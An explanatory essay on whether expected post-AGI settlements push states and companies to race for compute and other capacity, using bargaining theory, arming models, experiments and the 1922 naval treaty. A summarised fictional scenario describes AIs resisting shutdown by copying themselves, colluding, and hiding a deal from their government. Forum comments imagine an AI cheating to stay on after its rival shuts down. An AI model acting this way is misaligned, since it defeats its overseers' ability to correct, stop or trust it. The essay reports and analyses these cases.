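# Racing for capacity in expectation of a settlement after AGI

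## What the argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. Developers train and run AI on compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. Several states and companies want to build AGI, and more than one may succeed before any has a large enough lead to overrule the rest. They would then have to fight or reach a settlement, which is an agreement that divides resources or control between them.

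Suppose the parties expect to settle after AGI, and expect the stronger party to get the larger share. Each then has a reason to build capacity first. Capacity means whatever would count as strength when they divide things up, such as data centres, power stations, territory, industry or weapons. On this argument, the prospect of a peaceful deal encourages the parties to race for capacity beforehand.

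### The value handshake

The essayist Scott Alexander described an unusually complete kind of settlement in "The Hour I First Believed". *Values handshakes*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. In Alexander's example, humans build an AI designed to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one designed to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, they have little to gain from war. Either might lose everything, and both would divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to armies. The winner might be too weak afterward to resist a third party, and the loser might wreck the universe out of spite or strategy. If both can predict who would win, they also don't need to fight to find out.

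Alexander thinks that superintelligences that trusted each other would do better to merge than to divide the universe in half. In this merger, called a value handshake, a single system serves both sets of goals, weighted by each side's strength. If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI agree that the paperclip AI would win a war with 60% probability, the merged system pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. It can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, and it faces outside threats as one party.

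It is less clear how two AIs that distrust each other could carry out such a merger. One commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post about cooperation between AIs, proposed that they bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it at a site that both monitor, gradually move resources to it and then shut themselves down. Another pointed out that an AI could gain by cheating at the last step and staying on after its rival had shut down.

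Alexander counts military build-up among the wastes that a handshake avoids, but a side that builds up beforehand gets a larger share under his weights. If the paperclip AI had armed itself before the meeting and raised its odds of winning from 60% to 70%, the mix would be 70-30 instead of 60-40.

Bargaining theory defines "strength" more precisely. Its central concept is the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a settlement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) summarises the mathematician John Nash's solution, in which the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. A later variant gives extra weight to the side with more bargaining power.

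Suppose, for example, that war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the winner would take the rest. A side with a 60% chance of victory can expect 48% of the prize from fighting (0.6 × 0.8), and its rival can expect 32%. If both value a share in proportion to its size, Nash's solution gives each side its disagreement point plus half of the 20% that peace saves, for shares of 58% and 42%. Raising the stronger side's chance of victory to 70% would increase its share to 66%. If war would destroy half the prize, the same ten-point increase would add only five points to its share.

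With d for a disagreement point, the formula in this simple case is:

share of A = (1 + d of A − d of B) / 2

A therefore gains as much from worsening B's position without a deal as from improving its own. Weapons can benefit even a side that would lose the war, if it could do enough damage while losing.

### Four conditions

The argument from a future settlement to a present race needs four things to be true together:

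1. Rivals will settle, and none of them will conquer the others.
2. Shares in the settlement will follow strength.
3. Strength at that time will depend on capacity that the parties gather now.
4. Today's decision-makers foresee this and act on it.

Rivals might not settle at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the United States and China could both gain from a binding promise to share, since a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of having everything. Once superintelligence exists, though, the winner has no incentive to share, because a party with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule every rival, can take what it wants. A settlement could also fail between equals. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* cited the political scientist James Fearon, who attributed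 wars between rational states almost entirely to private information about strength and to promises that the parties cannot bind themselves to keep. AI may make both problems worse. The argument therefore applies to a world in which power stays fairly evenly spread and promises can be made binding, and many people who expect a race do not expect either condition to hold.

Formal work usually assumes that shares would follow strength. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that contest models derive the odds of winning or the shares of control from competing efforts. But the division rule, which turns the parties' positions into shares, could take another form. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of commentary on Alexander's essay, quotes his suggestion that strong superintelligences might give weaker ones extra weight, to do better in the cases where they themselves turn out weak.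 The commentary is sceptical, partly because nobody has said which imaginary starting position should count, for example, whether it must include an AI that never had a chance of being the strong one.

Timing may matter more than these refinements. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals tend to reflect mutual benefit when they are made before anyone knows who will come out ahead, and bargaining power once people know. If that is right, a party's share depends on its strength mainly in settlements made after that point.

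Some kinds of capacity built now will add more to a country's later strength than others. Land lasts, and power stations and chip factories last for decades and help to build more of themselves, but chips age quickly. If total compute keeps growing fast, what a country owns today will be a small part of what exists when the parties negotiate, unless an early lead compounds. Legal title may also count for little. *on owning galaxies* mocks the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, and blames it on a failure to imagine how different the future could be. This objection applies more to paper claims than to physical assets, because a working data centre gives power to whoever controls it, with or without a deed. Nash's theory doesn't protect past owners either. As *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* observes, the theory doesn't tie the disagreement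 point to what a party had before the parties met.

Whether anyone is building capacity with a later settlement in mind is a question of fact about particular people. Governments and companies could have strong reasons to build for a settlement without ever having thought of one. Only their statements and actions can show that they have, and most of their building has simpler explanations.

### A scenario with three AIs

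AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that ends in a settlement of this kind. It changes some of the assumptions of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast in story form. By December 2027, three AIs matter. Elara-3, which mostly shares its developers' goals, runs on compute that the US government has concentrated in one company. Deep-2, China's best model, secretly has its own goals and controls much of the country's military technology. Agent-4, an American model with hostile goals, spread copies of itself across the internet after the President ordered its shutdown, and more than a dozen governments now run it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 work together.

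Agent-4 could get what it wants by taking over the world or by making a deal with humans for future resources. It persuades governments to host it, which helps with both by giving it compute and access to weapons. Agent-4 and its partner, Deep-2, put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and they know that Elara-3 will soon surpass them because it has American compute. After an Iranian drone strike on a data centre fails to set off a wider war, they offer Elara-3 the Earth and a share of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would hold the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The AIs stay separate, so this is looser than a value handshake. They design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division, but it needs new chips that will take most of a year to make.

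Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. Elara-3 gives way because it dreads the deaths that a war would cause and prefers a small certain share to a gamble, while its opponents care little for the Earth and are much readier to take risks. Elara-3 therefore has more to lose if negotiations break down, and this disagreement point explains the result better than military strength does. The split between the two partners follows power more directly. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of a stronger state.

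The scenario's terms suggest that an earlier build-up of compute in the countries that host Agent-4 would have increased its share relative to Deep-2's. They also suggest that better American defences against drones and engineered viruses, built earlier, would have made a breakdown less frightening and the American share larger. More American compute might instead have led to an American victory without a settlement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, comments that the United States might "have simply kept racing and won everything".

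A state that builds capacity before it can trust its own AI may be increasing someone else's share. In the story, China's AI, Deep-2, gets half of space because of Chinese chips and weapons. It tells Beijing about the public arms-control treaty but not about the division of the universe, and the Communist Party later falls.

The story gives a consistent case in which the same build-up serves both conquest and bargaining, but it isn't evidence that events would go this way. The author followed the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he adds that similar turns come up often in the group's role-playing exercises.

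### Would rational AIs need a race at all?

The comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* contain an objection to the whole argument. One participant imagined an AI that fears a rival might switch it off and therefore visibly devotes resources to guarding its power supply, which starts an arms race. A second replied that the two would do better to merge. If a war would destroy some quantity of resources, the AI could concede half of that quantity to its paperclip-making rival and still have more than if it had fought. The first responded that if concessions depend on how many resources it would take to defeat a rival, the rival has an incentive to raise that amount by acquiring weapons.

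The second participant answered that the rival "doesn't need to invest anything". The AIs skip the arms race for the same reason that they skip the war. Both can foresee the race they could have had, including everything each would lose in it, and they can take that forecast into account when they bargain.

Others in the discussion doubted that the AIs could learn enough about each other to do this. An AI with a secret advantage may lose it by proving that it exists. Full disclosure might require both sides to hand their resources to a neutral arbiter before bargaining began, which would already be close to a merger. If superintelligences solved these problems, they would forecast who would have won an arms race by comparing each side's chips, energy, factories and land. The party with more of these could have built more weapons, so it gets the larger share without building any.

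The objection therefore removes the reason to stockpile weapons but not the reason to gather capacity. The participant's own illustration supports this. He wrote that if the paperclip AI has a button that can destroy half of what its rival values, the merged AI will make more paperclips. The paperclip AI must have the button, or at least the means to make one.

The AIs could also correct for the race for capacity itself, by estimating what each side could have gathered if it had tried, so that nobody would gain from having tried. This is coherent, but the forecast has to start from the people, money and knowledge that each side had in a particular year, and different years favour different parties. The AIs would need a baseline date, after which newly gathered capacity no longer counts towards shares, and the discussion offers no way to choose one. Another problem is that people are gathering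 capacity years before any such AI exists. A government that held back because it trusted future AIs to ignore everyone else's gains would lose heavily if they did not, whereas one that built anyway would at worst own some power stations it did not need.

### Other motives for the same build-up

Capacity has many uses, so a new data centre is weak evidence of why its owner wanted it. The owner may be gathering capacity to get better terms in a later settlement (the bargaining motive), but at least four other motives could also explain the data centre.

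The dominance motive is the wish to win outright, so that no settlement is necessary. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals that each decide when to deploy AGI, at some risk of catastrophe. Both are under pressure to deploy early if the winner takes everything, but not if they split the gains equally. The model fixes the equal split in advance, and a settlement whose shares depended on the rivals' strength would not remove this pressure in the same way.

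Companies can race for profit without any theory of the future. The AI Futures Project expects companies in a close race to bring powerful models to market sooner to raise capital, much of which would go into more compute. States may also race to defend themselves. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that they will do so even when catastrophe is likely, because certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse to them. Such a state wants to avoid ruin and may not be thinking about dividing anything. Some governments probably build large computing centres for prestige, as others have built space programmes.

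Four kinds of evidence would point towards bargaining, with different degrees of force:

- Actors say so. A minister or chief executive who explains an investment as a way to have a voice in later negotiations has stated the bargaining motive. Such statements are also a convenient way to sell spending that has other purposes, and a private memo would be worth more than a speech.
- Parties that cannot win still invest. This counts against dominance, since a country with a small fraction of American compute cannot expect to overrule the United States. Profit, defence and prestige remain possible.
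- Owners display their capacity. Strength that a rival does not know about cannot improve the terms it offers, whereas a party planning a surprise would hide what it has. Deterrence also calls for display, however, and display invites bluffing: a participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned the wooden missiles that he believed North Korea had paraded.
- The build-up quickens before talks or before a baseline date. Prestige gives little reason to hurry for a negotiator's calendar, so this sign is harder to explain away than the others, although a company might also rush to finish a profitable project before a treaty forbids it. A weaker party that is growing fast has the opposite interest in the calendar, and may drag out the talks until it has more to bargain with.

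## How the rule for dividing a prize changes what rivals spend on arms

Economists study how the division rule affects arming by using models in which two sides first buy arms and then divide a prize. They had wars, lawsuits and strikes in mind, but "arms" can stand for any kind of capacity.

### An example with two sides

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, proposed a simple family of division rules, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers. Two sides will divide a prize worth V. Each first decides how much to spend on arms, g1 and g2, without seeing the other's choice, and neither can get its money back. A fraction w of the prize then goes to the two sides in proportion to their arms, and they split the rest equally. The weight w therefore measures how closely shares follow strength, which is one of the four conditions of the argument about AGI. Side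 1's payoff is:

V × [w × g1/(g1 + g2) + (1 − w)/2] − g1

Side 1 keeps arming until one more unit of spending adds only one unit to the value of its share. The gain from an extra unit is wV × g2/(g1 + g2)², so it stops when this equals 1. The sides are alike and end up spending the same amount, g, which reduces the condition to wV/(4g) = 1. Each side therefore spends:

g = wV/4

With a prize of 100, the results are:

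| Weight on strength (w) | Each side spends | Both together spend | Each side has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each side gets half of the prize in every row. When shares depend entirely on strength, the rivals together spend half of the prize on arms that cancel out. Neither side would gain by cutting its spending alone. If one side spent only 4 in the first row, its rival's best reply would be to spend 16 and take 80% of the prize.

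This result holds however the sides split the part of the prize that does not depend on arms. If they split it 70-30, each would still spend wV/4, because arming would not change either side's share of that part. A settlement can therefore remove the incentive to arm even if it is unequal.

The formula also fits Nash's solution, where w is the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. In the earlier example, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so w is 0.8. If the prize is 100, each side would spend 20 on arms in that case, and 12.5 if war destroyed half the prize.

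Skaperdas finds that rivals who expect a settlement under Nash's solution spend exactly as much on arms as they would to prepare for an actual war. The settlement spares them the destruction of war but does not reduce their arming. If the rule follows strength more closely, they arm more than they would for a war. For example, if war would destroy half of the prize but the settlement gives full weight to strength, each side spends 25 to prepare for talks, compared with 12.5 to prepare for fighting.

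Skaperdas draws a lesson for the dispute in international relations between realists, who regard military power as the main thing that decides how states fare, and constructivists, who emphasise shared norms. In his model, both power and norms matter. A norm that lowers w makes both sides richer without changing their relative strength.

### When the agreed shares might not hold

Suppose that the two sides have already agreed to divide the prize equally, whatever their strength. This would be a threat-independent settlement, meaning one whose shares do not change when a side becomes better able to fight or do harm. Both think that the agreement will hold with probability c, and that arms will decide the shares if it fails. Their expected shares are the same as in the first example with w equal to 1 − c, and Skaperdas himself notes that the weight can stand for the sides' shared estimate of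 which rule will apply. Each side therefore spends:

g = (1 − c)V/4

With a prize of 100, each rival spends 2.5 on arms if the agreement has a 90% chance of holding and 12.5 if it has a 50% chance. Even an unreliable agreement is useful, since one that fails half the time halves spending on arms.

However, c may fall as one side pulls ahead. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) models two rivals who can toss a coin for a prize instead of competing for it. The coin gives each side an even chance whatever its strength, so for a prize of 100 the toss is worth 50 to each. A side whose spending is four times as effective as its rival's can expect 64 from the contest after paying its costs, so it refuses the coin. The stronger side starts to refuse when its spending is about 2.4 times as effective.

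That calculation applies to a side that has not yet paid for its arms. Once it has, a smaller lead may be enough to give it a reason to break a promise of equal shares. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a side with a 63% chance of winning can expect slightly more than half of the original prize from fighting.

Even when shares of the prize follow strength, the stronger side may do better by fighting. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, separate the preparations a side makes in advance from its effort in the fight itself. Their formulas imply, for example, that if strength rises with the square root of preparations and one side is three times as effective as the other, the more effective side gets 75% of the prize in negotiations but has a 90% chance of winning a war. For a prize of 100, its payoff after costs is about 66 from negotiating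 and 73 from fighting.

The difference comes from the weaker side. If it expects war, it spends less than 1 on preparations, because fighting would cost more money and it would probably lose. If it expects negotiations, preparations are a cheap way to get better terms, and it spends over 9, as much as the stronger side. The stronger side would therefore like to commit to war before anyone arms, although both would prefer to settle once armed. Its advantage in this example is large. When the sides are closer in strength, both prefer to negotiate.

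If c depends on the gap between the sides, the formula above understates how much unequal rivals will arm. The leader gains from a wider gap because it makes the equal division less likely to hold, and the leader gets more when strength determines the shares. The other side gains from catching up because a narrower gap makes the equal division more likely to hold. Exact equals don't have this extra incentive, since dividing the prize by strength would also give each of them half. An agreement on fixed shares is therefore most reliable when neither side has a lead, and the first signs of a lead could prompt both sides to arm more.

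### When capacity pays for itself

The arms in Skaperdas's model have no other use. A data centre is different because it can earn money for years before any negotiation. Suppose that capacity earns back a fraction r of its cost. Each unit then costs its owner only 1 − r, and each side's spending rises to:

g = wV/(4(1 − r))

With a prize of 100 and full weight on strength, each side spends 50 if capacity earns back half of its cost, and 125, more than the whole prize, if it earns back 80%. In both cases each side's net loss on capacity is 25, the same as when arms earned nothing. Compute spending that looks absurdly large compared with what is at stake may therefore involve only a modest sacrifice.

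The formula breaks down as r approaches 1, because owners would then build even if they expected no settlement. In practice, the first data centres may earn more than they cost and later ones less, as the best customers and sites run out. Only the later ones would depend on the prospect of a settlement, so changing the division rule would affect only those and might do little to slow a build-up that is mostly profitable.

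Both adjustments can apply at once. If fixed shares have a 90% chance of holding and capacity earns back half of its cost, each side spends 5 on a prize of 100, compared with 25 when strength alone decides the division and capacity earns nothing back.

### Three rules that reward threats differently

Skaperdas's weight w is a convenient simplification. Negotiators are more likely to appeal to a principle, such as equal gains or equal concessions, and these principles differ in how much they reward threats. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares how much arming each principle would cause.

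In the model, two sides dispute a piece of land. Each also has labour, and may have other land that nobody can take. In the first stage, each side turns some of its labour into guns, a choice that it cannot reverse and no contract can limit. The remaining labour works the land and produces goods. In the second stage, the sides divide the disputed land by a rule that both expected from the start. If they failed to agree, they would fight a winner-take-all war over that land, with odds that depended on their guns. Extra land adds less and less to output, so both sides prefer a certain share to a gamble that gives the same amount of land on average.

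A side's threat payoff is its disagreement point, which here means war. Its ideal payoff is what it would get if its rival accepted the smallest share that it would take rather than fight. The three rules use these two quantities as follows:

- Split-the-surplus gives both sides the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice makes both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
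- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after two game theorists, moves each side the same fraction of the way from its threat payoff to its ideal payoff.

A numerical example shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose that a side with all of the land produces 100, that output rises with the square root of land, and that one side has a 60% chance of winning a war. The threat payoffs are 60 and 40, and the ideal payoffs are about 92 and 80. The rules then give:

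| Rule | Stronger side's output | Weaker side's output | Stronger side's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 80 | 60 | 64% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 78 | 63 | 61% |
| Equal sacrifice | 76 | 65 | 58% |

With even odds of victory, all three rules would divide the land equally. Raising one side's odds from 50% to 60% therefore adds 14 points to its share of the land under split-the-surplus, but only 8 under equal sacrifice.

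Anbarci and colleagues prove that identical rivals buy the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Under any of these rules, each rival gets half of the land and gives up the same output for each gun. The rules differ only in how much land one more gun would bring. Since neither side gains land from the extra guns, both are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus.

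Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly increases its owner's claim, while both sides bear the loss from a smaller total to share. Under equal sacrifice, a gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff because it uses up labour, and it helps the owner only by also lowering the rival's ideal payoff.

Equal sacrifice is less sensitive to threats than the other rules, but threats still affect it. A side's ideal payoff depends on the least its rival would accept, which depends on how the rival would do in a war. In the example, the side with the stronger army still gets 58% of the land, and in the model identical rivals still arm. Only shares that ignore strength, like those in the last row of the first table, remove the incentive to arm.

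The ranking also depends on diminishing returns. If output rose in proportion to land, all three rules would give the same shares, and the choice among them would not change how much anyone spends on arms. Many human wants have diminishing returns, but the paperclip AI in Alexander's essay values the last unit of resources as much as the first. Two such AIs would gain nothing from replacing split-the-surplus with equal sacrifice.

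Very unequal rivals may not agree on a best rule. Anbarci and colleagues could not solve this case with algebra, so they ran numerical simulations. Sometimes no rule was best for both sides, but only when the sides differed substantially. The stronger side may prefer a rule that rewards threats, because the larger share is worth more to it than the savings from a smaller arsenal. This is more likely when the disputed land matters little, since the sides then spend little on guns and have little to save. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever the best rule for both sides.

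The paper suggests that diplomats who condemn threats while their own countries arm may do some good by preserving a norm that gives threats less weight. But this works only if the sides still follow the norm after they have armed. In the numerical example, the stronger side would gain about 4 units of output by insisting on split-the-surplus at the last moment. If both sides expect the stronger one to do this, they will arm for split-the-surplus from the start.

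### Gains from trade

A rule that gives some weight to strength can still lead to no arming if the sides need each other enough. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) shows this in a model of two countries with equal resources. Each can spend part of its resource on guns, and whatever the two have left goes into a pool that they must divide. Each country turns its share of the pool into a different good, and the two goods together are more productive than either alone. The countries trade after a settlement, whereas a war would give the whole pool to the winner and prevent trade.

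The gains from trade depend on how easily one good can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 2, trade doubles what the countries can produce, so half of the pool with trade is worth as much as the whole pool without it. When σ is below 2, a country would rather have half of the pool and a trading partner than the whole pool without one.

Under equal sacrifice, neither country arms when σ is 2 or less, because each country's ideal division leaves its rival enough to trade with, and guns cannot change that division. When σ is above 2, the ideal division again depends on the threat of war, so both countries arm.

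Split-the-surplus is less dependable at keeping countries unarmed. When σ is between 1.5 and 2, either both countries stay unarmed or both arm, depending on what each expects of the other. When σ is below 1.5, both arm, even though the gains from trade are larger. A country that arms alone would still leave its rival a share big enough for profitable trade, so it has less to lose by arming first. Under Nash's solution, both countries arm however large the gains from trade are.

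At the threshold of σ = 2, the paper's formulas imply that each country would spend half of its resource on guns if it expected war, a third in the armed outcome under split-the-surplus, a fifth under Nash's solution, and nothing under equal sacrifice.

Doubling total output is a demanding condition for trade between modern states to meet, and it may be even harder to meet after AGI if each side's AI can make whatever the other side produces. Rivals could still depend on each other for things only one of them has, such as a scarce mineral or a key step in making chips, but that dependence would have to last until the settlement.

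### When the bargain has to be repeated

In the one-period model of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, war never happens, because settling is better for both countries whatever arms they have bought. They warn that settling may not be better over a longer period, because countries that settle today will have to negotiate again later and may have to arm again each time, while the winner of a war may never need to.

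Skaperdas works through a case of this kind. War settles ownership for good but permanently destroys part of the prize. Peace preserves all of it, but the sides must arm before each new division because they cannot make a lasting agreement to disarm. If they value income in the next period half as much as income now, his formula implies that they fight unless war would destroy more than a third of the prize. If they value it 90% as much, they fight unless war would destroy more than about 82%.

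The more rivals care about the future, the more they spend on arms in every period to protect their position, because each round of bargaining takes place under the threat of a war that would decide the whole future. A treaty that the parties expect to renegotiate every few years would not avoid this spending, but a value handshake would, since two AIs that have merged do not need to bargain again.

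The argument about AGI has another weakness. If shares follow strength and the bargain never ends, rivals who care about the distant future may decide that outright victory costs less than continued bargaining. A build-up that began as preparation for talks would then serve the dominance motive.

### Experiments with coin tosses and contests

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. Kimbrough and colleagues recruited 180 students at a private American university and paired them in contests for a prize of 100 tokens. Each player could spend up to 100 tokens, and spending more raised the chance of winning. One player's spending was four times as effective as the other's in some pairs and one and a half times as effective in the rest. In half of the sessions, the players could first agree to toss a coin for the prize. If either refused, they went on to the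 contest. Each session had 30 rounds, and players changed roles and partners after 15.

The coin is a threat-independent settlement, and the theory makes sharply different predictions for the two kinds of pair:

| Stronger player's advantage | Predicted spending by each | Stronger player's expected payoff from the contest | Weaker player's expected payoff from the contest | Expected payoff from the coin | Prediction |
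|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 50 | Both accept the coin |
| 4 to 1 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 50 | The stronger player refuses |

The players partly followed the theory. The coin flip reduced conflict more between players of similar strength, but some of them still fought, even though both stood to gain from the flip. It also reduced conflict between very unequal players, because some strong players accepted an even chance when fighting would have earned them more on average. The theory predicted that they would always refuse. They may have thought the flip was fair, disliked the uncertainty of a contest, or misjudged the odds.

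This is encouraging for settlements that ignore strength, but the experiment made acceptance easy. The computer enforced the result of the coin toss, so the loser could not then choose to fight. The stakes were also low, since $20 of the $24.90 that players took home on average was a participation fee. Most importantly, the experimenters assigned each player's strength, and players bought arms only after somebody had refused the coin toss. The experiment therefore tested whether people accept a fixed division, but not whether expecting one makes them arm less beforehand.

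A settlement can hold without binding enforcement. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), players could ignore the outcome of the procedure and fight anyway, but many kept to it. Members of groups that had paid to take part were much more likely to honour the outcome. Overall, though, there was more conflict when taking part required a fee than when it was free or compulsory. A fee may discourage some groups from joining, and those who pay may have been more willing to cooperate from the start. An entry fee could thus raise c among the parties to an agreement while leaving more rivals outside it.

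Who sets the division may matter as well. Schaller and Skaperdas describe a 2017 experiment by Herbst and colleagues in which players either received a proposed division from outside or had to bargain over one themselves. Unequal power led to more conflict only when the players bargained. Herbst and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty about what the other player would demand. If so, rivals have a reason to fix shares, or at least a rule for calculating them, before their strengths diverge. Schaller and Skaperdas add that none of the experiments on unequal power they reviewed tested investments made before bargaining, the part of the theory most relevant to a race to build compute.

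Laboratory evidence supports the claim that concern for the future can make conflict more likely. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) studied rivals who cannot make binding agreements about arms, in a setting where a victory changes later rounds in a way that a settlement does not. As their model predicted, subjects chose destructive conflict more often when the future mattered more. This is the opposite of the familiar idea that people who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate.

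Damage in that experiment did not depend on how many arms the players had. *The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up experiment, compared the same set-up with one in which more arms caused more damage, and found that conflict was less likely in the second. Rivals may therefore have a stronger reason to settle if their build-up also makes war more destructive, although by then they have already paid for the arms.

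## Two treaties: warships in 1922 and Antarctica in 1959

Unlike the players in these experiments, governments have sometimes had years to build before a division they expected. In 1922 the main naval powers divided the right to own battleships roughly in proportion to the fleets they had or were building. In 1959 twelve governments active in Antarctica agreed that nothing they did there while their treaty was in force would count towards a claim to territory.

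### A ratio based on existing fleets

The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were building or planning battleships against one another. The US government invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington. On the opening day, 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates with a complete plan (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). It called for the three largest navies to scrap dozens of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and start no new ones for at least ten years.

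The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, which would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. After the ten-year pause, the navies could replace old ships up to a ceiling of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Hughes argued that the shares had to reflect existing strength because "one nation is as free to compete as another". In bargaining terms, he was using tonnage to measure each country's disagreement point.

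Ships under construction also counted, according to how complete they were. The United States had spent more than $330 million on 15 unfinished capital ships, some of them over 80% complete. Hughes offered to scrap them all. He asked Japan to scrap seven new ships, including two battle cruisers for which it had only gathered materials. Japan would also have to abandon eight planned ships, which did not count toward the tonnage totals. Britain would give up four very large ships that it had ordered but not begun. The plan counted these as 172,000 tons because Britain had already spent some money on them.

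A ship could therefore improve its owner's bargaining position even if it never went to sea. The United States was building more capital ships than Britain and Japan together, and it obtained formal equality with Britain, whose navy had been the largest in the world for more than a century. The United States then scrapped most of the unfinished ships that had supported its claim. American wealth mattered too, because British ministers doubted that Britain could afford to stay ahead.

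An article from the U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Britain and Japan both welcomed the pause in building but resisted the ratio. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan also had a good reason to want American construction stopped, because a treaty offered it security at sea without the expense of a new generation of capital ships, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains. The American delegates knew they could hold out for 60%, because US codebreakers had read the cables in which Tokyo allowed its delegation to accept that figure.

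An unrestricted race might not have produced the same ratio. Congress had become much less willing to pay for warships, and Japan might have built well past three fifths of American strength. Hughes's method credited the United States with ships that Congress might never have paid to finish.

### The battleship Mutsu

Hughes's list of unfinished ships to scrap included the Japanese battleship Mutsu. Japan replied that the ship was finished, since it had entered service on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened. Public feeling also made the Mutsu hard for Japan to give up. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) quotes the historian George Herring as saying that schoolchildren's collections had paid for part of it.

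A newspaper report from December 1921, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes the compromise. Admiral Kato, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio but pleaded to keep the Mutsu. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, agreed, provided the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older ships to offset the Mutsu. The United States would keep the Colorado and the West Virginia, two nearly complete battleships, and Britain could build two new ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives the final ceilings as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

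The ceilings for the three largest navies had each risen by 5%, so Japan's share was exactly what Hughes had first offered. Japan kept one modern battleship, while each of its rivals gained two. The argument over whether a single ship counted thus led to five battleships that the original plan would have scrapped or forbidden.

### Did anyone build in order to be counted?

Governments had begun most of the ships on Hughes's list years earlier, for reasons unrelated to a conference. The American programme dated from 1916, during the war, and Japan laid down the Mutsu in 1918. Evidence of a bargaining motive comes from decisions leaders made or considered after the war.

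At the Paris peace conference of 1919, President Woodrow Wilson used the prospect of a second large naval building programme as leverage over Britain. The United States agreed to hold back ships it had not yet ordered, and Britain supported a clause Wilson wanted in the founding document of the League of Nations. His successor, Warren Harding, at first favoured a major naval build-up to gain an edge before any disarmament conference met, according to The National Interest's *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes*. Harding's motive was almost purely to improve his bargaining position. Hughes, his Secretary of State, saw that a build-up would provoke other countries to build more, and the administration called the conference without one.

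Britain may have gone further and ordered ships purely to have something to bargain with. Navy General Board, a website for naval enthusiasts, says the government formalised the orders for its four new ships a few weeks before the conference for this reason alone, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. The site calls this the consensus among historians. But the Admiralty wanted the ships and had spent many months designing them, so the conference may have affected the timing of the orders more than the plan to have the ships. If the account is right, Britain brought 172,000 tons to the negotiations for little more than the cost of some contracts. Anyone who divided shares of power by planned compute would face the same difficulty, because companies may never build the data centres they have announced.

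The timing of the Mutsu's completion looks suspicious, but it is only weak evidence that Japan rushed the work. The ship took almost 17 months to go from launch to service, whereas its sister ship, the Nagato, had taken about a year. Japan may still have hurried the last few weeks.

The American plan also tried to prevent navies from preparing for the end of the pause. It barred them from making parts of hulls, engines or guns before the authorised date for a replacement ship. Navies could not buy warships abroad or dispose of their own in a way that might add them to another navy.

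### What the ratio left out

Hughes proposed the 5:5:3 ratio for smaller warships too, but the treaty applied it only to capital ships and aircraft carriers. The ceilings, in tons, were:

| Type of ship | Proposed for the US and Britain, each | Proposed for Japan | Treaty limit for the US and Britain, each | Treaty limit for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 500,000 | 300,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
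| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 | 48,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 | 270,000 | No total | No total |
| Submarines | 90,000 | 54,000 | No total | No total |

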